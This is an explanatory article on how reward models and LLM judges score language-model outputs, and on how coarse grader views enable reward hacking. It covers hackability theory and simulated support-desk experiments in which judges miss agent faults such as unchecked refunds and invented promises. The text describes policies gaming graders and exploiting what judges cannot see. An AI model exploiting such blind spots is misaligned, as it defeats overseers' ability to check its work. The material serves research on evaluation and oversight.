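# Reward models and language-model graders that judge outputs through coarse summaries

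## How reward models and language-model graders score an output

Reward models and language-model graders are AI models that score the outputs of other language models. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. Developers then use the scores in a second phase, post-training, to shape how it answers. The model writes many answers to each prompt, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score better. People could never score that many answers by hand, so developers leave most of the scoring to programs and other models. Developers also use the scores to compare finished models or to pick the best of several answers.

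A *grader* is any model that scores or ranks outputs, and the *policy* is the model whose outputs it scores in training. A *reward model* is a grader trained on preference data to return a number for a prompt and response. An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to score, compare or check outputs and reply in words or numbers. Both are used to approximate the *true quality* of an output, meaning how good it is for its purpose. The *proxy reward* is the score that training increases. It diverges from true quality when a grader misses differences that matter, because it never received the relevant part of the output, failed to detect it, or used a scale too coarse to reflect it. Graders also make the opposite error of giving different scores to equally good outputs.

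### The trained reward model

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, a list of typically several thousand numbers, from which it would normally predict the next token. In the standard design, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers add a small *linear head* that takes the vector h at the last token of the prompt and response and turns it into a single score:

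r = w · h + b

The head multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from the list w, sums the products and adds a constant b. The score can therefore reflect only what the single vector h contains about the response, however long the response is.

The weights, along with those of the language model underneath, come from comparisons. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Language models can do the marking too, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the probability that one response beats another to the gap between their scores:

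P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability that the preferred one wins is one half and the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.881 and the loss falls to 0.127, while if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability, so it is about a quarter as large when the preferred response leads by 2 points as when the two are tied (0.119 against 0.5).

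The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change the loss. The constant b cancels out for the same reason. A score of 3.2 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt.

The label on each pair records which response won, but not by how much. An annotator who prefers one answer because it is slightly clearer produces the same kind of training example as one who rejects an answer because it is dangerous. Lambert notes that even when annotators rate responses from 1 to 5, developers most often reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Disagreement among annotators can restore some of the lost information about strength. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the first response in pairs of a certain kind, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.41, the natural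 logarithm of 60/40; if 95 do, it is lowest at 2.94. But this gap reflects how widely annotators agree, and they can all agree even when the difference between the responses is minor.

Meta's Llama 2 team tried to include the strength of each preference directly in the loss by subtracting a margin m from the gap between the two outputs' scores. If the outputs were rated 5 and 2, for instance, m would be 3, and a score gap of 2 would give a loss of 1.313 instead of 0.127. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

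Some reward models return more than one number per response. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that a solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues find that process reward models are good at reranking finished answers, but step-by-step labels are expensive, and in large training runs the computation needed for the extra scores has outweighed the benefit.

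### Language models as judges

An LLM judge grades by generating text, so it needs no new head. It receives instructions and the material to grade, then writes a reply, often reasoning before it gives a verdict. A program then extracts the verdict from the reply. Developers sometimes train a language model specifically for grading and call it a *generative reward model*. It is still an LLM judge, because it gives its verdict as text.

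The simplest approach is to ask a grader to score one output. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one baseline judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1. A second baseline judge does the same but is also given a reference answer for comparison. Ties are likely because the scale has only ten steps.

A judge can also choose between two outputs. A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models, instructs the judge to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, and to disregard their order and length. The judge must explain itself briefly, then print a verdict for the first answer, the second, or a tie. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges that cannot declare a tie. They reason at length about exactly two responses, then name a winner.

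A single choice between two outputs doesn't give either one a score, but many such choices can be combined into scores. With 32 candidates, a judge can compare every pair (496 comparisons) and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. If only the winner matters, a knockout tournament needs just 31 comparisons.

The third format is the *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

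reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues score a response against a rubric in which essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For a question about combining ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the essential criterion might be a warning about bleeding, the important one advice to ask a pharmacist, and the optional one the name of an alternative painkiller. A response that warns about bleeding and names an alternative, but never mentions a pharmacist, scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. One that only gives the warning scores 0.5. Checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has a single criterion.

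Many rubrics also include penalties. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives harmful behaviour a negative weight. It adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets, then divides by the sum of the positive weights. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, train policies on rewards of this form. With weights of 5, 3 and −4, a response that meets both positive criteria but includes the harmful behaviour scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 8 = 0.5, and a response that includes only the harmful behaviour scores −4 / 8 = −0.5.

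Yes-or-no criteria are one format among several. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls them *atomic* and distinguishes them from *analytic* rubrics, which score each dimension of quality separately, and from *holistic* grading, which gives one overall judgment. These formats can be combined. Gunjal's team also gave a judge the complete rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria, and this version gave their best results overall.

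### From scores to better outputs

In *best-of-n selection*, the policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. The selection doesn't change the policy. It can take place when a user asks a question, or earlier, when developers prepare training data. In its technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA describes sampling several chat responses from another company's model and having a generative reward model select the best one for NVIDIA's own model to learn from.

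In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the choice of grader mattered a lot when graders picked from the same 32 candidate answers to each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A trained reward model with 27 billion parameters picked a correct answer 55.8% of the time, GPT-4o 56.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before choosing 77.4%. But on RewardBench, a common test of how well graders pick the preferred response of a pair, the same reward model beat the reasoning judge by 94.3% to 91.2%. So reasoning helps most when the grader has to work out which answer is correct, and a grader's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will do a different job.

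Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected score. Left alone, this can carry the policy into kinds of text on which the grader's scores no longer mean much. The classic objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

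Here x is a prompt, y a response from the policy π, and π₀ the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy more often produces responses that are rare under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

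This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between any two responses by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by ten. Two responses with the same score keep their old odds, whatever their true quality. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal policy, but the formula shows that with a weaker penalty, a smaller gap produces the same shift. NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)*, the documentation for one training stage of Nemotron 3 Super, lists a KL penalty of 0.0001. At that value, a gap of 0.00023 would in principle be enough for a tenfold shift. Plesner and colleagues trained with no effective penalty.

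The raw score seldom drives the update directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the recent systems discussed below, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Four responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.141, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of the differences within a group, so a small difference between responses can count as much as a large one. If all the scores are equal, every advantage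 is zero and the group provides no training signal.

### Which graders developers use for which tasks

Developers mostly use programs to check outputs when they can, for example by comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. The developers of Mellum 2 restricted reinforcement learning to prompts with such a check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that they did this to avoid training a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the learning signal.

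Conversation has no such check, and pairwise judging is common there. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained its smaller Nemotron 3 model on checkable tasks first, then used a large generative reward model to improve its chat. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA lists pairwise comparison by a generative reward model as the main source of reward in the corresponding stage.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which output a scalar score, for its V4 models. It kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and grades outputs using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge.

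Rubrics are most widely used in expert and long-form work. In medicine, the judge for *Baichuan-M3* (2026) checks a response against one rubric clause at a time, with weights from −10 to 10. Plesner and colleagues use rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions. For long research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 4 instead of yes or no, and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. For creative writing, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have a judge compare pairs of responses against criteria that change during training. Human readers preferred the resulting model's writing to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

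Rubrics are appealing partly because they seem to train better policies than a bare rating does. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over the 1-to-10 rating baseline, though GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and that test, which may inflate the result. Their gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but harder to attribute to a judge's preferences.

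Some developers combine graders to avoid relying on just one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. An LLM judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and for part of the data a program also marks it right or wrong. The developers combine the two signals at a ratio of nine to one and credit the program with keeping the model from gaming the judge.

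These recipes come mostly from developers who release their models' weights, so they may not represent the whole industry, and Lambert still treats the linear-head reward model as the standard kind. Cost also affects the choice. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks costs $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus graded one criterion per call, while Gemma graded up to three. They could afford to use Opus to evaluate the finished policies, but not to train them.

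## What it means to judge through a coarse summary

No grader uses everything about an output. A program that checks the answer to a maths problem ignores the working, and a judge with a five-point scale gives a 4 to many different essays. Whether this does harm depends on what the grader leaves out.

Let x stand for an output, together with whatever else its quality depends on, such as the prompt or a source document. A *summary* s(x) is any description of x. A grader judges through s if some function g turns the summary into the score:

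score(x) = g(s(x))

Two outputs with the same summary always get the same score or, if the grader is partly random, have the same probability of getting each score. The summary is *coarse* if at least two outputs of different true quality share it.

Read literally, this definition covers nearly every grader. The score is itself a summary (s is the score and g returns it unchanged), so a grader judges through a coarse summary whenever it gives the same score (a *tie*) to two outputs that differ in quality. Saying that a grader does this is therefore a weak criticism on its own. It matters more which outputs share a summary, how much they differ in quality, and how often the policy produces them.

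*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds a general account of reward hacking on the same idea. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. In the paper's notation, true quality depends on many features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The grader computes C(z), where C is a compression that gives many different behaviours the same score. A flawed grader might give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score.

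### Where differences disappear

An output passes through three stages on its way to a score. The grader receives a *view* of it, forms an internal representation of that view, and reports a point on a scale:

output → view → internal representation → score

Any of these steps can reduce two different outputs to the same representation, and no later step can then distinguish them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) traces this limit to the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

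Loss at the view, meaning the part of a run that the judge is shown, is the easiest to prove. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses τ for an agent's complete run (the task, the reasoning, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the final answer) and V(τ) for the judge's view of it. If a fault leaves V(τ) unchanged, the judge gets identical input for the faulty run and the clean one, so on average it can't flag the faulty run more often. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk with a 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions of those runs just as often, so these rates aren't evidence that it detected the faults.

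Sometimes the missing material is outside the output. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that received only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Given the passages as well, the same judge flagged the error. The reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no cost information, and a judge that sees only the reply can't tell the two cases apart. A judge that knows building costs might still have suspected an error, but Kumar and colleagues treat such background knowledge as a partial and unreliable substitute for the passages.

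At the second stage, the grader receives the relevant text but misses the difference. This also happened in Mohammadi's support desk, where he measured *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of the original clean runs it flags. When the judge received every step but was told to assess only the reply, it scored 0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged. When told to check each step, it scored 1.00. The judge received the faults both times, so the lower score came from how it processed them.

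A model can also represent a difference internally but lose it when producing a score. In a reward model, any change in the vector h that is perpendicular to the linear head's weights w leaves the score unchanged. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss in LLM judges. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 and recorded each model's activations just before it gave its rating. They then trained *probes*, very simple classifiers, to predict expert ratings from a few dozen features of those activations. On coherence, Gemma's own ratings agreed with the experts at 0.500, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the probe reached 0.681. Most other comparisons also favoured the probes, though Gemma's own ratings did better on consistency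 (0.639 against 0.557).

This is decent evidence that judges contain information that is missing from their outputs, but it probably overstates how much. The probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings, so they also learned how the experts use the scale, which nobody had taught the judge. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test data.

When a judge's scores lose information about quality, responses of different quality can get the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values and gave tied scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare responses directly. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, GPT-5 picked that response 78.5% of the time, so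 it could often tell apart responses it had scored equally. However, a direct comparison also shows the judge both responses at once, so the scale was not the only thing that changed. Kumar and colleagues found that their judge also used less than the full capacity of its scale, though the gap was smaller. A five-point scale can carry up to 2.32 bits of information per response, and their judge's scores carried 1.56.

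The remedy depends on the stage at which information is lost. A judge that never received the passages needs more context rather than a finer scale, and the reverse is true for a judge that detects the error but rounds it away in its score.

### Noise, reversals and oversensitivity

Graders also make other errors that can look, from the outside, much like those caused by a coarse summary. A noisy grader, for example, gives the same output different scores on different runs, and averaging helps. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.2, small enough to reveal a real one-point gap between two outputs. But averaging can't separate two outputs that share a summary, because their averages converge to the same number.

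Reversing the order of two outputs is worse than merging them into a tie, because a program that breaks ties at random still picks the better output half the time, whereas one that follows a reversed ranking never does. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) reports scores that appear to show both faults. An LLM judge without access to the context rated peer reviews of research papers on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviews that misrepresented a paper's methods averaged 0.913 and faithful reviews 0.909, which is nearly a tie. The actual reviewers' reports averaged only 0.383, which is a reversal if they were better than the reviews that misrepresented the paper.

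When a judge merges outputs that differ in one quality, it can rank them in the wrong order if they also differ in another. For example, a judge that misses factual errors but notices clumsy prose will tie a true and a false answer that are equally well written, and it will rank a well-written false answer above a clumsy true one.

Low agreement with people doesn't by itself show that a judge ranks outputs in reverse order. In the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, agreement between Gemma's fluency ratings and the experts' was −0.419, below chance. But their measure penalises a judge for scoring everything too low, even if it puts the summaries in the right order. Gemma may have scored the summaries lower because the instructions called for text free of formatting problems and every summary was in lower case.

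The opposite fault to merging is giving different scores to equally good outputs, which *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls *oversensitivity*. The same grader can have both faults. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines S as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it, and R as the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should. It proves that any combination of the two is possible. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Showing that a judge ignores length and formatting therefore doesn't show that it would notice a changed claim.

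### When a summary does no harm

A summary is harmless when true quality depends on nothing beyond it, so that some function k recovers the quality from the summary:

true quality(x) = k(s(x))

Kumar and colleagues build on work by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby to derive a condition for pass-or-fail verdicts. A summary of the source material is adequate if any two sources with the same summary would lead to the same verdict on every possible output, so it can leave out a great deal. Viswanathan and colleagues show that when true quality has only two levels, a two-level score can capture it without losing information.

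The condition concerns only what information affects the score, so a grader could have a perfect summary and still misuse it, for instance by rewarding wrong answers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that one number can carry exactly the ordering that a task needs, which seems right for the question at hand. A total of 2 on a test with three equally weighted questions doesn't reveal which two the student answered correctly, but if only the total matters, nothing relevant is lost and raising the total is the right goal. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues instead that a single score reduces all N dimensions of quality to one, leaving only a 1/N share under the grader's control. This argument has more force when people can't agree on how to weigh the dimensions, or when developers need the score to show them what to fix.

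A pass/fail check of a maths answer uses the coarsest useful scale, one bit per response. If the purpose is to get the right number, the check still measures everything that matters, and two correct solutions tie because they are equally good. If students are going to study the working, the same check becomes a coarse summary. Wang and colleagues point out that a model then earns the same reward for guessing the answer and making up the steps as for working it out.

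Whether a summary is coarse depends on what the score is for as well as how many levels it has. A tone score from 0 to 100 has 101 levels, enough for 6.7 bits, but none of them need reflect whether the answer is true. A correct and an incorrect reply in the same friendly tone get the same score, and a friendly wrong answer can score 90 while a curt right one scores 60. But if a company wants to know how courteous its replies are, the tone score may be all it needs. Chen and colleagues make the same point about edits: rewriting a passage in a different register should change a verdict on its tone but not a verdict on the strength of its claims.

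### Hackable proxies and simplifications

The tone score might still track quality fairly well on ordinary answers, if careful writers also tend to be polite. The trouble starts when training pushes the score up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy can lead such a process astray. They compare policies by their value J, the total reward a policy earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

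J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the true reward ranks one above the other, as long as it never reverses their order.

A *simplification* has to meet a stricter standard. Whenever one policy is truly better than another, the proxy must rank it at least as high. Policies that tie under the true reward must also tie under the proxy, and the proxy must tie at least one pair that the true reward ranks differently. The proxy value is therefore a function of the true value that never decreases and is flat somewhere, which makes a simplification a coarse summary that drops some distinctions between policies without adding or reversing any.

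Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. One proxy rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0], and another rewards the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0]. Eight cleaning plans are possible:

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
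| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable. It gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. Because it reverses the true ranking, the proxy is also not a simplification of the true reward.

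Among these eight plans, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable because it never scores a plan above one with a higher true reward. It isn't a simplification, though, because it scores cleaning only the attic 1 and cleaning only the kitchen 0, when the two are equally good. It also gives the same score to some plans with different true rewards.

"Unhackable" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 under this proxy, the highest score available, and so does cleaning all three rooms. A robot with a perfect score can therefore leave the kitchen dirty indefinitely. The proxy gives it no reason to prefer a dirty kitchen or a clean one, and if cleaning takes time that could earn reward elsewhere, the robot will probably skip the kitchen.

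The proxy is a real simplification if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner and the proxy just counts clean rooms. All eight plans have different true values, so there are no true ties to preserve. The count gives some plans the same score, such as cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, but it never reverses the order of two plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (3). Skalse and colleagues offer a rough rule that details can safely be left out if together they matter less than any single detail that remains, but they warn that no simple rule covers every case.

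Additive rewards make selective merging difficult. An owner might not care about the attic as long as the bedroom and kitchen are clean. An additive reward can give "all three" and "bedroom and kitchen" the same score only if the attic's reward is zero, and then the attic doesn't count in any other plan either.

So far the robot has followed one fixed plan. The result changes with *stochastic* policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, as language models do when they sample text. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, has a true value of 1 but a value of 0 under the earlier proxy [1, 1, 0]. A robot that cleans only the attic, every other day, has a value of 0.5 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

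When policies can mix outputs, any non-constant proxy that gives outputs of unequal quality the same score will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or if they rank every policy identically. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) For single-step tasks, suppose a proxy ties outputs a and b, and a is truly better. If some output c scores higher than both, a policy that nearly always produces b and occasionally produces c outscores one that always produces a, although its true quality is lower. If nothing scores higher, some output d must score lower, since the proxy isn't constant. A policy that nearly always produces a and occasionally produces d then scores below one that always produces b, although it is better.

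The general proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards disagree about which small changes to those counts leave value unchanged, some nearby policy scores higher on one reward and lower on the other. Considering only policies close to the best one, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't prevent this.

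A finite set of policies allows more unhackable proxies. In their second theorem, Skalse and colleagues claim that for any true reward, some non-constant proxy is unhackable even though it ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Two policies never meet this condition, because any two points lie on a line. A proxy for them can only agree with the true order, reverse it or tie the two policies, and a tie makes the proxy constant.

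A grader can still be useful even if it ranks some policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to reach either one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects more broadly to treating every disagreement between proxy and true reward as harmful, since different errors affect training in different ways.

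A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what developers worry about. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. Suppose the robot starts out with an independent 80% chance of cleaning each room. Its true value is 2.4, and the proxy [1, 1, 0] correlates with the true reward at 0.82. Training on that proxy could produce a robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. This would raise the proxy value from 1.6 to 2 and lower the true value from 2.4 to 2.

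## What the grader is shown

A customer-support agent can refund the right amount without checking that the customer is eligible, then send the same reply it would have sent after checking. Developers often grade such agents with a judge that reads only the customer's request and the final reply. However capable the judge is, it cannot tell from these whether the agent checked eligibility.

The proof is short. If g is the request and a the final reply, the judge's chance of flagging a run is f(g, a) for some function f. A faulty run τ and its clean version τ₀ with the same reply share both g and a, so

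P(flag τ) − P(flag τ₀) = f(g, a) − f(g, a) = 0

This difference is the expected paired discrimination for the fault. A larger model or a better prompt would change f, but the two terms would still cancel.

The argument fails if the judge can look things up, for instance in the order database. It also holds only if the two replies are identical, and a real agent that skips a check may word its reply differently.

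### Six planted faults at a support desk

Mohammadi built his simulated support desk to measure how much this limit distorts ordinary tests of judges. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The software is designed to allow shortcuts, so it will pay an unchecked refund.

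A fixed script handles every case correctly and produces the clean runs. To plant a fault, a program changes one step of a clean run and replays the tool calls, so the tool outputs are always genuine. Each faulty run therefore comes from a clean run that differs from it by a single edit, and nobody has to label the runs by hand. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six fault types, 400 in all.

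Two of the judges used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. One read the request and reply and assessed the reply, while the other read the whole run and checked each step. The table gives their recall, which is the share of faulty runs they flagged. The figures in brackets give paired discrimination for the 251 faults whose parents were in the test set.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
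|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |
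| *Clean runs flagged by mistake* | | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge tended to flag refunds in general, so its recall of three quarters on unauthorised refunds is misleading without the figures in brackets. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, and none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Unauthorised amounts can occur only in refund cases, so the judge flagged them at a high rate too. When Mohammadi reran the judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on the first four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%. Its paired discrimination was zero in both runs.

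Sorting faults by severity doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. Subtracting the flag rates for the clean parents left 39 and 5 percentage points, all from the two fault types that change the reply.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. This uncertainty matters when faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, all of the judge's flags would be correct at the observed rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at a rate of 3.6%. At that same 3.6% rate, 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct.

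The step-checking judge missed most of the invented promises. The fault adds one of four fixed sentences to the reply. The judge caught the sentence about a €10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply ended by saying the agent had cancelled a subscription, though nothing else in the run mentioned one. The judge checked all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Its written reasoning discussed the reply in at least 39 of its 41 misses, and in at least 11 it named the invented content and accepted it. A fuller view made this fault no easier to catch, because the reply-only judge could already see the added sentence.

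The full view also didn't help Llama 3.1 8B with the same step-checking prompt. The model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

### Separating the view from the instructions

The two 14B judges differed in both their input and their task. Mohammadi published his predictions, then ran all four combinations of input and task to separate the effects. He also added the missing clean versions, so that each faulty item was paired with the clean version it came from.

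| Judge reads | Judge's task | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Assess the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

Telling a judge to check steps it can't see doesn't help it find faults that leave the reply unchanged. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair, in which the model answered identical prompts differently.) When the judge can see the steps, its instructions affect which faults it reports. The judge that saw everything but was told to assess only the reply still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount. It flagged 32 of the 50 invented product codes and only 6 of the 50 redundant lookups, which do no harm to the customer.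 So the missing 0.31 may be partly due to the judge following its instructions and ignoring faults that had no bearing on the reply.

The results look different when the agent makes its own mistakes. Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all because the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, while the step-checking judge flagged only 6. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if the case were resolved. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. Both comparisons are imperfect because the checker can't detect two of the six fault types and the same model acted as agent and judge.

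The planted faults probably make the step-checking judge look better than it would on real failures. Two thirds of them leave the reply unchanged by design, whereas none of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's word for word. They also break one step at a time, while real failures tend to spread to later steps. The zero for a reply-only judge holds for any model, but the other figures come from two small models in one simulated office, and a current frontier model might well catch the invented promises.

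### Finding the evidence in a long run

A support-desk run has about six steps, so a judge can easily read it in full, but tasks on a desktop computer can take hundreds. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,373 such tasks drawn from 166 hours of recordings. The median task has 121 steps, each with an action and a screenshot.

Annotators for this benchmark wrote pairs of instructions that differ in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out both. Each failure pairs a recording with the other instruction, so the run is competent and complete but does the wrong thing. In one 115-step example, the user wants a logo with a triangle, and the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested. When the researchers removed the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 98.9% of the runs, matched and mismatched alike, so a grader can't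 identify the failures from the recordings alone.

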